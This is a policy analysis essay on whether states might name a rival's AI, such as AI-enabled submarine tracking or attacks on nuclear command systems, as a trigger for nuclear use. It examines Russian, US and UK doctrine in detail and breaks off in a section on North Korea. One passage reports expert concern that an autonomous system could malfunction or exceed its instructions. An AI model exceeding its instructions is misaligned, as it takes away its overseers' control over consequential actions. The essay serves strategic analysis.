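# Writing a rival's AI capability into the declared conditions for nuclear use

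## What a declared nuclear threshold is, and what an AI threshold would add

Most nuclear-armed states publish some of the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons. These statements, known as declaratory policy, usually name events such as a nuclear attack or a conventional invasion that endangers the country. A newer worry is that a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) could one day help find and disable a state's nuclear forces, and a government with that worry might consider adding the rival's AI to its published conditions. No state is known to have done so. The state most likely to want such a condition would be a nuclear-armed one that is falling behind in AI.

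### Declared policy and secret plans

A nuclear threshold is the point at which a state says it would consider using nuclear weapons, or at which others believe it would. Crossing it does not make nuclear use automatic. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the official English text of Russia's current doctrine, the listed conditions only "enable the possibility" of nuclear use, and the president makes the decision. The American threshold is defined more loosely. According to the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review Fact Sheet* (2022), the United States would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances", to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners.

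Employment policy, by contrast, consists of the mostly secret plans and orders for using the weapons. In the United States the president issues guidance, the Pentagon turns it into plans, and the plans give the president options in a crisis. As Mount and Kristensen explain in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump* (2024), President Biden reportedly issued new classified guidance in April 2024, and the law required the Pentagon to send Congress a report on it. The five-page public report, the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), describes the guidance as consistent with declaratory policy.

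A state can change its nuclear plans without changing its declared policy, and a rival that read only the declaration would miss the change. On 5 August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed a review that will recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), both men confirmed that declaratory policy would remain unchanged, and they gave little indication of whether any additional tactical weapons would be used to start a nuclear conflict or to respond to one.

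### Why states publish conditions, and why they keep them vague

A declaration has no binding force. *N, FU* (2009), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, describes declaratory policy as words that control no instruments and lack the force of law. States still publish declarations because they serve several audiences. They warn adversaries that certain actions carry a nuclear risk. They also reassure allies who rely on another country's arsenal that its protection covers them, which a 2021 article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks gives as one reason Washington makes declarations at all. Declarations can also promise states without nuclear weapons that such weapons will not be used against them, which weakens their reason to build their own.

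*Nuclear Narratives*, a report from the London defence institute RUSI, points to a tension between statements meant to deter and those meant to reassure. A threat broad enough to worry a rival may also worry allies and bystanders. Some governments have preferred to say little or nothing. Russia kept its deterrence policy paper classified until 2020, according to *What is known about Russian nuclear deterrence policy*, a summary by the Russian state news agency TASS. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and so declares no conditions for using them.

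States that publish their conditions for nuclear use tend to leave them partly vague. The Arms Control Association's survey of the nine nuclear-armed states, *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances*, describes the French position as "calculated ambiguity". It also reports that Pakistani officials fear a clear red line would let India's military provoke Pakistan while staying just below it. American officials have given a broader reason for ambiguity. According to the 2022 review, as quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, the US posture "is intended to complicate an adversary's entire decision calculus", starting with the choice to instigate a crisis. Russia lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among the principles of its deterrence.

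An AI clause would be poorly suited to vague wording. A phrase like "vital interests" can stay vague because everyone agrees on the clearest cases, such as a large invasion, but there is no such agreement about dangerous AI. A rival that cannot tell which of its programmes the clause covers cannot deliberately stay below the threshold.

### The fear behind the clause

Deterrence between nuclear states depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first strike. An attacker that expects to be destroyed in return has little reason to attack. States protect their second-strike capability by hiding their weapons and spreading them out. The United States, for example, divides its nuclear weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines.

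Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, in order to reduce or prevent retaliation. The practice is old, and the United States openly acknowledges it. The Department of Defense reports that American guidance requires counterforce capabilities to reduce adversaries' ability to use nuclear weapons against the United States and its allies.

A counterforce attack can disable nuclear forces without destroying any warheads. These forces receive warnings and orders through the sensors, links and people that make up nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, describes the last part of this system. A national leader decides, and the order passes down a human chain of command, which must deliver a genuine order to the launch crews and prevent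 a launch without one. An attacker who broke that chain could prevent working missiles from being used.

AI might help an attacker in either way. The same article gives the example of combining AI with advanced sensors to locate submarines. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) adds cyberattacks on the systems that transmit launch orders. Goldstein and Salib think it far from obvious that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could easily disable an arsenal. But a government could still fear that it might, without being certain.

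A state can threaten to retaliate after most attacks, but it could not carry out that threat after an attack that removed its means of retaliation. A government that fears such an attack therefore has a reason to act, or at least to issue a warning, while its forces still work.

Goldstein and Salib describe several ways a government might act. It could spread launch authority among more people, so that killing one leader would not stop retaliation. It could build a "dead hand", a system that launches the arsenal automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile large enough to wreck the world's climate. These steps would all raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. A published warning looks mild by comparison, because a government can issue one quickly and later withdraw it, without changing any weapon's state of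 readiness. This is probably the best argument for considering the clause, though it depends on whether the rival believes the warning and knows what it forbids.

### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is whatever takes a rival across the declared threshold. Triggers differ in what the rival must have done, and four kinds matter for an AI clause.

| Trigger | What crosses the threshold | A nuclear example |
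|---|---|---|
| Capability | A rival possesses or deploys something, before it attacks | A rival bases nuclear missiles in a neighbouring country |
| Act | A rival does something | A rival launches ballistic missiles |
| Effect | A stated harm occurs, whatever weapon caused it | An attack puts the state's existence in danger |
| Combined | A rival commits an act and also has a stated capability | A state that owns nuclear weapons invades with conventional forces |

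Act triggers are the easiest to find in print. The first condition on the Russian Foreign Ministry's list is reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. American policy relies more on effects. The Pentagon defines a "strategic attack" as a nuclear attack of any scale, or a significant non-nuclear attack with "strategic-level effect", and the non-nuclear part of that definition doesn't specify a weapon.

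The combined trigger resembles an exception in the pledges that the United States, Russia, Britain and France made in 1995. Each promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, each made an exception for a state that attacks in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon state. Like the combined trigger, this exception requires both an attack and a standing fact about the attacker, though here the fact is an alliance rather than a capability.

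A threshold based only on capability differs from the others because a rival can cross it without hurting anyone. It also stays crossed for as long as the rival keeps the capability, whereas an invasion or missile attack ends. The state that made the threat must therefore keep explaining why it has not acted. Russia's doctrine lists weapons that a rival might possess or deploy as dangers for deterrence to neutralise, separately from its conditions for nuclear use.

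### Three things an AI clause might name

"A rival's AI" could mean at least three things in a nuclear doctrine, and each would commit the declaring state to a different factual claim.

Under the broadest version, a rival would cross the threshold by building AGI or superintelligence. This capability trigger would give the earliest warning but would be the hardest to define. Goldstein and Salib borrow the definition in the charter of OpenAI, the American AI company, under which AGI means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. Two governments could look at the same system and disagree about "most", and the definition doesn't measure danger to nuclear forces. The clause would also threaten nuclear war over AI that left a country's second strike intact. Goldstein and Salib consider such a world, in which one country uses AGI to win proxy wars while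 its rivals' arsenals remain intact.

A narrower clause would name an AI-enabled counterforce system, such as a network that tracks missile submarines by combining many sensors. This is still a capability trigger, but it is tied directly to the harm that the declaring state fears. That state would have difficulty knowing whether the system exists. During the Cold War, states could use satellites to watch a rival build silos and submarines. AI work is done mostly in private and for civilian reasons, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out, and even an inspector inside the building could not tell what a computer was doing without seeing the code it was running. The article makes this argument about treaties, but it applies at least as strongly to a unilateral threat, since the threatening state would have no inspectors. The sensors may also have ordinary naval uses. And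 because nuclear states have lived with counterforce for decades, the drafters would have to say how much better a system must become before it justifies a nuclear threat that older systems did not.

The last version would name an AI-enabled attack on nuclear forces or on NC3. This is an act trigger, because the rival has to do something, and the declaring state would have to prove less about the rival's laboratories than under the other versions. Russia's conditions already cover much of this. They include actions against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces, and they don't mention the tools used. If an attack by any means already crosses the threshold, naming AI adds little more than emphasis.

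AI adds doubt about whether an attack was intended, and by whom. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* covers proposals that experts from both countries published shortly before the planned September 2026 meeting of Presidents Trump and Xi. According to the article, an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might struggle to tell an accident from an order, with perhaps only minutes to decide. A threshold triggered by an attack also comes late, because a completely successful attack would leave the state unable to carry out its threat.

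The earlier a clause takes effect, the more the declaring state must prove about things it cannot see. A combined trigger is one attempt to avoid this problem. It might cover, for example, a non-nuclear attack on nuclear forces by a state that has deployed an AI-enabled counterforce system. The declaring state would still need some evidence of the system, but it could also point to the attack, which is visible.

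### Whether any state has such a clause

As of early October 2026, no published nuclear doctrine is known to name a rival's AI as a condition for nuclear use. The evidence is firmest for Russia and the United States. Russia's 2024 text does not mention AI; the closest item is "unmanned combat vehicles", which appears in its list of dangers. The Pentagon's 2024 report on nuclear employment strategy does not mention a rival's AI either, although it includes a commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. For the other nuclear states, the finding rests mainly on the Arms Control Association's survey, last reviewed in January 2025, which lists no AI condition for any of the nine nuclear states. The survey only summarises doctrines, and its North Korean entry stops at 2018, so it could have missed an obscure or recent clause.

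China's November 2025 white paper on arms control reaffirmed the country's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). The white paper also covers AI, but *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) places AI on Beijing's arms-control agenda, alongside outer space and cyberspace.

When governments speak about AI and nuclear weapons together, they mostly make promises about their own conduct. The United States, Britain and France have committed to human control over nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in November 2024. The "red lines" that experts proposed in 2026 also concern conduct, such as an AI system autonomously attacking nuclear command networks, and neither the United States nor China has officially endorsed them.

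Rivals' non-nuclear technology has already shaped declared US nuclear policy. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) records that Washington rejected a no-first-use pledge because of the non-nuclear capabilities its competitors were developing and fielding. The United States kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, but did not name any of those capabilities as a trigger.

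Few states would have both the motive and the freedom to go further. The leader in AI would gain little from a rule that makes leadership in AI grounds for nuclear use. China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a clause allowing a nuclear response to a rival's AI, or to a non-nuclear attack, would break that promise. Goldstein and Salib describe the AGI race as one between the United States and China, and either could fall behind. Russia looks like the more natural candidate today. It has a large arsenal, no pledge against first use, and a published list of conditions for nuclear use that it rewrote in 2024.

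## How Russia's 2020 and 2024 doctrines separate capabilities from conditions for use

Russia sets out when it might use nuclear weapons in two published documents. The Military Doctrine of 2014 covers war and defence in general. The other document deals only with nuclear deterrence. President Vladimir Putin approved its first public version by Decree 355 of 2 June 2020 and the current version by Decree 991 of 19 November 2024. In June 2026 the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the two documents contain every situation in which Russia may use nuclear weapons, according to *Рябков озвучил сценарии, при которых Россия может использовать ядерное оружие* (2026), a report in the Moscow business daily Ведомости. If he is right, an AI threshold would become declared Russian policy only if it were added to one of them.

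### The wording before 2020

Under the 2014 Military Doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons in response to an attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, or to a conventional attack "when the very existence of the state is under threat". The Carnegie Endowment (2015) traces this second condition to the 2000 doctrine and describes it as practically unchanged since then, although the 2010 doctrine narrowed it. The 2000 doctrine referred to large-scale conventional aggression in situations critical to Russia's national security, and the 2010 doctrine replaced this with the phrase about the state's existence. The wording widened again in 2024, when the new text brought back the word "critical".

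The Carnegie Endowment also points out that the condition mirrors American, British and French principles from the Cold War. Those governments kept the option of a nuclear first strike while the Soviet Union and its allies had a large advantage in conventional forces. The West later gained that advantage, and Russia adopted the same policy. An AI clause would extend this reasoning to another field in which a nuclear state had fallen behind.

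Moscow already has some of the motive for writing a rival's AI capability into its conditions for nuclear use. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* describes how Russia built up nuclear options for regional wars to offset its perceived conventional weakness against NATO. It adds that Moscow sees many recent developments, including technological ones, as signs of a possible US counterforce posture.

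### A list of dangers and a list of conditions

The 2024 text has 26 numbered paragraphs. The paragraph numbers below follow *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), an informal translation by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College, with the Russian original attached.

Paragraph 15 lists ten "military dangers". These are developments that could grow into "military threats", meaning threats of aggression, as the political and strategic situation changes. The purpose of nuclear deterrence is to neutralise them. Several are simply things that a rival has:

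- nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and the means to deliver them (15a);
- missile defences, cruise missiles, shorter-range ballistic missiles, precision and hypersonic weapons, attack drones and directed-energy weapons such as lasers (15b);
- missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and strike systems in space (15d);
- nuclear weapons stationed in countries that have none of their own (15e).

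The list of dangers also includes conduct, such as large military exercises near Russia's borders, attempts to cut off part of its territory, and actions aimed at wrecking environmentally hazardous sites. The last two would be plainly hostile, but the drafters still classed them as dangers.

Paragraphs 18 and 19 set out the conditions for use. In paragraph 18, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to the use of weapons of mass destruction and against conventional aggression of a certain gravity. Paragraph 19 lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. Each requires an event, such as a missile launch or an attack on a critical site, so a rival cannot meet any of them merely by having a capability.

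The Russian nouns support this division. In paragraph 15 the dangers come from a "potential adversary", whereas conditions 19(b) and 19(c) refer to an "adversary". The doctrine does not define when a potential adversary becomes an adversary, but the change in wording fits a step from peacetime rivalry to conflict. The doctrine also gives no rule for deciding when a danger has become a threat.

Russia also considers capabilities when deciding whom to deter. Under paragraph 9, it directs its nuclear deterrence at states and coalitions that regard Russia as a potential adversary and have either weapons of mass destruction or significant conventional forces. A rival's capabilities do not determine when Russia may use nuclear weapons.

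### What the 2024 revision changed

Simon Saradzhyan compared the 2020 and 2024 doctrines for Harvard's Belfer Center on the day the new one appeared. The conditions for use changed, and the list of dangers grew from six to ten. The additions to the list were expanding alliances, large exercises, the isolation of Russian territory and attacks on hazardous sites.

| Condition | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
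| 19(a) Ballistic missiles | Reliable data on a launch against Russia or its allies | Unchanged |
| 19(b) Weapons of mass destruction | Use against Russia or its allies | Also covers use against Russian forces and facilities abroad |
| 19(c) Critical sites | An attack on sites whose disruption would undermine the nuclear response | Unchanged |
| 19(d) Conventional aggression | Against Russia, when the state's very existence is in jeopardy | Against Russia or Belarus, when it creates a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity |
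| 19(e) Air and space attack | No such condition | Reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross Russia's border |

The change to the condition on conventional aggression has attracted the most attention. A state can lose a province and survive, so some losses would meet the 2024 condition but not the 2020 one. Ivan Arreguín-Toft, an editor at Russia Matters, which published Saradzhyan's comparison, objected that Russia alone decides what its territory includes, and that it now counts Crimea and the Donbas. The word "critical" limits the condition somewhat. Савенко (2026) points out in *Россия расширила условия ядерной доктрины, почему это не привело к применению оружия* that a border violation or a damaged military site does not by itself show that a threat is critical. The decree contains no numerical scale for deciding when a threat is critical.

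The 2020 condition on conventional aggression covered only Russia. The 2024 version extends it to Belarus as a member of the Union State (the political association between the two countries), but not to Russia's other allies.

Condition 19(e) is entirely new. It requires neither a nuclear payload nor any damage, and the drafters left "massive" undefined. Like the condition on ballistic missiles, it would let Russia respond before the weapons land. It also fits awkwardly with paragraph 18, which limits the right to use nuclear weapons to the two cases described above. The text is consistent with treating a mass launch either as a sufficient condition in its own right or as early evidence that grave conventional aggression has begun.

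The joint-attack rule is in paragraph 11, outside the list of conditions for nuclear use. If a non-nuclear state attacks Russia with the participation or support of a nuclear state, Russia treats this as a joint attack by both. Putin had announced the rule on 25 September 2024, and Saradzhyan thinks it was meant to discourage Western military help for Ukraine. Savenko stresses the rule's placement because paragraph 11 concerns who counts as an attacker, while a different section covers when Russia may use nuclear weapons. The doctrine would still not allow nuclear use against a supporting state unless the attack also met one of the listed conditions. In form, the rule comes close to a combined trigger, with aggression as the act and the supporter's nuclear arsenal as the capability.

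Elena Chernenko of the newspaper Kommersant noticed a smaller change. The 2020 doctrine described nuclear weapons as "exclusively" a means of deterrence. The 2024 doctrine omits "exclusively" but still describes nuclear use as a last resort.

The revision also left Russia's two documents inconsistent. The 2014 Military Doctrine, which Ryabkov had indicated legally outranks the deterrence paper, still used the older phrase about the state's existence. Saradzhyan concluded that the government would have to update or replace the doctrine.

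### Whether the threshold fell

Some specialists saw a real change. Yevgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general who chairs the council of the PIR Center, a Moscow research group, said that the doctrinal threshold had fallen "quite significantly", though he expected the West not to believe it. Alexander Graef of the University of Hamburg also saw a lower threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. The French institute Ifri (2025) reached the same conclusion. It wrote that Russian military elites had called for an urgent overhaul of deterrence as early as 2022, and that the new doctrine was part of an effort to rebuild deterrence's credibility.

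Others thought little had changed beyond the wording. Sam Greene of King's College London called the text "a relatively minor revision of a document". Matthew Bunn of Harvard saw it as an attempt to frighten Western publics and judged that the short-term probability of nuclear use had not risen. William Alberque, formerly of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, summarized the whole doctrine as Russia will use nuclear weapons whenever its president decides to. The White House reported no change in Russia's nuclear posture.

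Saradzhyan supplies the best evidence that Moscow was writing down an existing policy. Russian war games had rehearsed nuclear use in response to threats to the country's territory for years. Since 2022, Putin and other senior officials had said at least 11 times that a threat to territorial integrity could lead to nuclear use, and at least 12 times that a threat to sovereignty could. They sometimes presented these conditions as existing policy before the published doctrine contained either one.

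These positions are mostly compatible, because they concern different thresholds. The declared threshold for nuclear use in response to conventional attack fell, because the 2024 wording covers cases that the 2020 wording left out. The threshold in Russian planning may always have been lower than the 2020 text implied, in which case the revision brought the declaration closer to the plans. The absence of AI from the published text is therefore weak evidence about whether Russian planners worry about it.

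Officials still stress different parts of the same document. Ryabkov said in June 2026 that an attack on Russia's territorial integrity could, in the worst scenarios, bring a nuclear response even against states without nuclear weapons. In October 2026 the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia did not intend to use nuclear weapons against European countries because its doctrine ruled this out, according to Ведомости's *Песков* (2026). The 2024 text contains no exemption for Europe. Peskov's statement is consistent with it only if he assumed that no European country would attack Russia or join an attack on it.

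### Could paragraph 19(c) cover a cyberattack?

Paragraph 19(c) comes closest to the fear behind an AI clause, and Russia did not change it in 2024. It covers an adversary's *воздействие* (vozdeystvie) on critical state or military sites, where disabling those sites would wreck the response of Russia's nuclear forces.

Translators disagree about the key word, *воздействие*. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute uses "strike", the Belfer Center uses "attack", and the Foreign Ministry's 2024 English version uses "actions", which is closest. The word means acting on something to affect it, and Russians use it for influence and exposure as well as force. The phrase for disabling, *вывод из строя*, means putting something out of action, not necessarily destroying it.

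Most of the other conditions specify the means of attack, referring to ballistic missiles, weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, and several types of aircraft and missile. Paragraph 19(c) has no such limit. On a plain reading, a cyberattack, with or without AI, on the system that carries launch orders would therefore qualify if it could stop Russia's forces from responding.

This is an inference from the wording, as the 2024 text does not mention cyberattacks, define *воздействие* or list the sites. The vagueness would also allow Moscow, if it preferred not to escalate after a cyberattack, to say that the affected system was not critical enough to count.

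In the condition, the phrase about wrecking the nuclear response describes the site, and the attack itself need only have affected that site. Read literally, the condition could cover an attack that failed, and perhaps an intrusion that Russian engineers discovered before it had disabled anything. Defenders often cannot tell whether hidden software is there to collect information or to cause damage later, and a government that suspected the second might conclude that a rival had already met the condition.

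AI that only finds nuclear forces would fall outside 19(c) until someone used its information in an attack. A network that tracks Russian submarines from a distance, for example, does not act on them, however accurate it becomes. To address such a network earlier, Russia would have to add to the doctrine.

### Where an AI entry would go

Paragraph 8 permits amendments as external and internal conditions change. The listed principles of deterrence include adaptability (*адаптивность*) to dangers and threats. Drafters could add an entry on AI without creating a new kind of document, but its effect would depend heavily on where they put it.

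Russia could most easily add a rival's AI capability to the doctrine's list of dangers. Beside missile defences and anti-satellite weapons, a new entry might refer to "AI systems able to locate or disable nuclear forces" that a potential adversary possesses or deploys. Russia would then be declaring that its nuclear deterrent exists partly to neutralise such systems, without claiming a new right to use nuclear weapons. It could make that declaration on thin evidence, since a mistake would have no automatic consequences.

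Such an entry would have modest effects. NATO countries already possess many of the weapons in paragraph 15(b), and that possession has never been a condition for nuclear use. The existing entries also cover some military AI, such as attack drones that choose their own targets and improved software for missile defence systems. They don't cover systems that are mostly software and data, such as a program that combines readings from many sensors to find mobile missiles.

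Russia could instead amend paragraph 9 to include advanced AI among the capabilities that make a state a target of its nuclear deterrence. This would change very little now, because the United States already qualifies through its nuclear weapons. It might matter for a future rival with powerful AI and weak conventional forces.

An entry in paragraph 19 would do more, and its meaning would depend on the trigger it described. A condition covering an AI-enabled attack on nuclear forces could duplicate 19(c) and make it seem narrower, because a reader might conclude that 19(c) had never covered attacks by other unnamed means.

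A condition based on possession would break the pattern of the list, because Russia would be claiming that nuclear use had become possible although no one had attacked it. Paragraph 18 would need rewriting too, since both of its cases are responses to something an attacker has done. Evidence of possession would also be harder to obtain than evidence for conditions 19(a) and 19(e), which depend on "reliable information" about launches that radars and satellites can detect within minutes.

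The joint-attack rule could be a model for a combined trigger. Russia could declare that it will treat any attack on its early-warning radars as the start of a disarming strike if the attacker has deployed an AI-enabled counterforce system. The capability would change how Russia interpreted an attack that might otherwise look limited, such as one on a single radar, but Russia would still have to wait for the attack to happen.

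None of these entries would cover AI in Russia's own nuclear forces. The doctrine's only relevant provisions are its general rules on centralised command and presidential authority. These imply that a human makes the final decision, but they do not specify how far machines may shape the warnings and advice that reach the president.

### How a danger can drift towards a condition

The doctrine lists dangers separately from conditions for nuclear use, but something listed as a danger can later appear in a condition. Cruise missiles, drones and hypersonic weapons were among the dangers in 2020 and reappeared in 2024 in condition 19(e), which applies only if a rival launches them in large numbers and they cross the border. AI could follow the same path, first being listed as a danger and years later appearing in a condition about a particular kind of attack.

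Officials can also state a condition for nuclear use before it appears in the doctrine. Saradzhyan thinks the repeated claims about sovereignty and territorial integrity prepared the ground for the 2024 wording. If so, an outside observer might first hear of an AI threshold in a speech that described it as existing policy.

Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, provided a clear example in an article on sovereignty and nuclear weapons for the Moscow Journal of International Law. TASS published extracts on 23 November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Not Only Entitled But Also Obligated* (2026) reproduces long passages in English, and Эксперт's *Дмитрий Медведев назвал условие для упреждающего ядерного удара* quotes some of the Russian.

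Medvedev says that under the doctrine, an adversary's creation of "military threats" can make a pre-emptive nuclear strike a practical question. He includes threats created by the massive use of non-nuclear air and space weapons that could lead to man-made, environmental or social catastrophes. The 2024 text contains each part of this claim but does not combine them. The massed air and space attack resembles condition 19(e). The catastrophes come from paragraph 15(h), which lists attacks on environmentally hazardous sites as a danger. "Military threats" comes from the opening of paragraph 15, where the term describes what dangers may become. By combining these parts, Medvedev ties nuclear use to a stage that the doctrine addresses through deterrence.

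His summary departs further from the text, saying that the doctrine in effect allows a pre-emptive strike if the state's very existence is under threat or the country has suffered "unacceptable damage". The 2024 decree dropped the phrase about existence, which appeared in the 2014 Military Doctrine and the 2020 decree. Paragraph 13 of the 2024 decree does use "unacceptable damage", but to describe the damage that Russia must be able to inflict on an adversary. A strike made after Russia had suffered such damage would also not be pre-emptive in any ordinary sense.

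The doctrine lets Russia fire before it has been hit, since conditions 19(a) and 19(e) rest on information about weapons already launched. Pre-emption in Medvedev's sense could come before any launch. He concedes that the doctrine "does not directly provide for the preemptive use of nuclear weapons". The Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság therefore describes the pre-emptive reading as his own interpretation (*Medvegyev*, 2026).

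Medvedev's other scenario is more relevant to AI. He argues that a Western transfer of nuclear weapons to Ukraine, open or covert, could compel Russia to act pre-emptively to neutralise the threat. Paragraph 15(e) lists nuclear weapons on the territory of a non-nuclear state as a danger to be neutralised by deterrence. In Medvedev's version, Russia might neutralise it with a strike, even if Ukraine had not used the weapons, so the capability itself would in effect be the trigger. Because he includes covert transfers, Russia might also have to act on intelligence about something hidden, as it would with a rival's AI.

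The article did not change Russian policy, and Medvedev wrote that the war in Ukraine had not yet created an immediate need for nuclear use. Still, his office gives the argument some weight, since under paragraph 24 the Security Council sets the main directions of nuclear deterrence policy. If Russia added AI to the list of dangers, a senior official could make the same argument about it without amending the doctrine again.

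### Karaganov's proposal for a mandatory response

Sergei Karaganov, a Russian political scientist and nuclear hawk, wants to change the doctrine's text. According to Business Recorder, for more than a year he was the most prominent advocate of the revision that Moscow made in 2024. He had called the earlier doctrine irresponsible and even suicidal, because it led Russia's enemies to think that Moscow would hardly ever use a nuclear weapon.

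In 2026 Karaganov asked for another revision of the doctrine, and his wording varied. *Karaganov* (2026), RT's translation of his article for the Russian magazine Profile, proposes a clause about aggression by a coalition with greater "economic, demographic, and technological potential", in which case nuclear use "may become unavoidable". In an interview about two weeks later, reported in Вести.ru's *Политолог призвал к дальнейшему изменению ядерной доктрины РФ*, he did not mention technology but went further, saying that Russia should be obliged, and not merely entitled, to use nuclear weapons if a country or coalition with greater economic and demographic potential wages war on it.

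A third version, in Dagens' *Putin adviser issues chilling nuclear warning to NATO*, includes both the obligation and "scientific-technical potential". This is the strongest form of the proposal, but it is also the least well sourced, because Dagens takes the quotation from the British newspaper Express. The article and the interview do establish separately that Karaganov wants technological superiority in the doctrine and nuclear use to be mandatory.

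Every version of the proposal is a combined trigger that requires both a war against Russia and an opponent with superior resources. A lead in AI would presumably count as superior technological potential. Karaganov's reasoning would also appeal to a state that was losing an AI race, because he argues that nuclear weapons, in the right numbers and with the right doctrine, make non-nuclear superiority impossible. He also wants Russia to rely on nuclear deterrence against drones and "other new forms of warfare."

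The obligation would conflict with the existing text by reducing the president's discretion under paragraph 20 and the uncertainty that is a principle of deterrence under paragraph 16. It is also hard to reconcile with Karaganov's own article, which recommends conventional strikes first and nuclear strikes only if escalation continues.

The capability half of the trigger would make little difference. Karaganov writes that Russia's opponents in the present war already have superior economic and demographic potential, so by his account they would meet that condition with or without a new AI system. The trigger would then depend only on the outbreak of war, and the clause would not specify how large the war had to be.

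## What other nuclear states declare, and the precedents for threatening over a capability

Like Russia, the other nuclear states tie nuclear use to attacks or to the harm attacks cause. None appears to have publicly said it might use nuclear weapons merely because a rival has a particular weapon or technology. But governments have threatened force over a rival's new capability several times since 1962, usually outside their nuclear doctrines. Those threats are the closest precedents for an AI clause.

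### The United States and Britain

The *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, from President Trump's first term, is the American text that comes closest to addressing the fear behind an AI clause. It kept the older phrase "extreme circumstances" and added that these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples included attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, and the systems that detect and assess attacks. An AI-enabled cyberattack on any of these would qualify if it were significant enough. This is an act trigger much like Russia's condition 19(c), but more explicit because it mentions warning systems.

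The examples took up two sentences. An essay published by NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear risks, calls them unprecedented. The 2010 review had also limited nuclear use to extreme circumstances, but the essay argues that the two documents differ dramatically in what counts as extreme. An AI clause could enter American policy in the same way, as a new example of "extreme circumstances" with the phrase itself unchanged.

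The 2018 review also discusses capabilities but makes none of them a threshold for nuclear use. The United States promised not to threaten non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with nuclear weapons, but reserved the right to adjust that promise as technologies for non-nuclear strategic attack evolve and spread. A country could therefore lose this protection because of a new technology, before it had attacked anyone. The Pentagon also wrote that a breakthrough that left US nuclear forces or their command systems highly vulnerable would "dramatically affect" American nuclear policy, but did not explain how.

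Britain made a similar reservation in its 2021 Integrated Review of defence and foreign policy, saying it may reconsider its own promise to non-nuclear states because of weapons of mass destruction or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact". Advanced AI could fit that description, so this may be the closest any nuclear state's declared policy comes to listing AI among its conditions for nuclear use. It would have little effect on the AI race, however, because the promise never covered the two leaders, the United States and China, which have nuclear weapons.

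The 2022 review, produced under President Biden, dropped both the examples and the reservation, leaving a general reference to attacks with strategic effect. The administration rejected no first use. It also put off declaring that the weapons' sole purpose was to deter nuclear attack, partly because some allies are especially vulnerable to devastating non-nuclear attacks. In a smaller change, the review removed hedging against an uncertain future from the 2018 list of roles for nuclear weapons. A threshold based on a rival's future AI would be a hedge of that kind.

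The second Trump administration has not replaced these texts. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby told senators that he did not plan a formal posture review and that the first Trump term's declaratory policy was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). The Pentagon began a less formal nuclear strategy review instead. Officials confirmed in August that declaratory policy would stay the same, but they may have meant either the 2022 wording, which is the most recent, or the 2018 wording that Colby had praised. Only the 2018 wording mentions attacks on nuclear forces and NC3.

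The strategy review, which concerns employment policy, will add limited options and give less weight to damage limitation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), which cites NBC News. Damage limitation means defeating an enemy's nuclear forces by destroying them on the ground, intercepting them in the air or disabling them without physical force. A state that fears AI-enabled counterforce largely fears this mission, so a smaller role for it might weaken the case for an AI clause, if the rival believed the change. The Arms Control Association reported that Colby told the August conference that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" because both have nuclear weapons.

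In *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), the same organisation argues that damage limitation encourages Russia and China to launch early in a crisis, before American weapons can destroy theirs. But it reports that Colby does not necessarily want to eliminate the requirement. The details were still not public in late November, when Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley asked for a classified briefing, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*.

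### North Korea's law on attacks judged to be coming

North Korea has a longer list of conditions and a lower threshold. Its 2013 law, as CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* summarises it, reserved nuclear weapons for deterring an invasion or attack by a nuclear state and for retaliating against one. The law that replaced it in September 2022 has five conditions. AKIpress' *North Korea declares being a nuclear state* gives a short version, after the South Korean news agency Yonhap:

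- an attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction;
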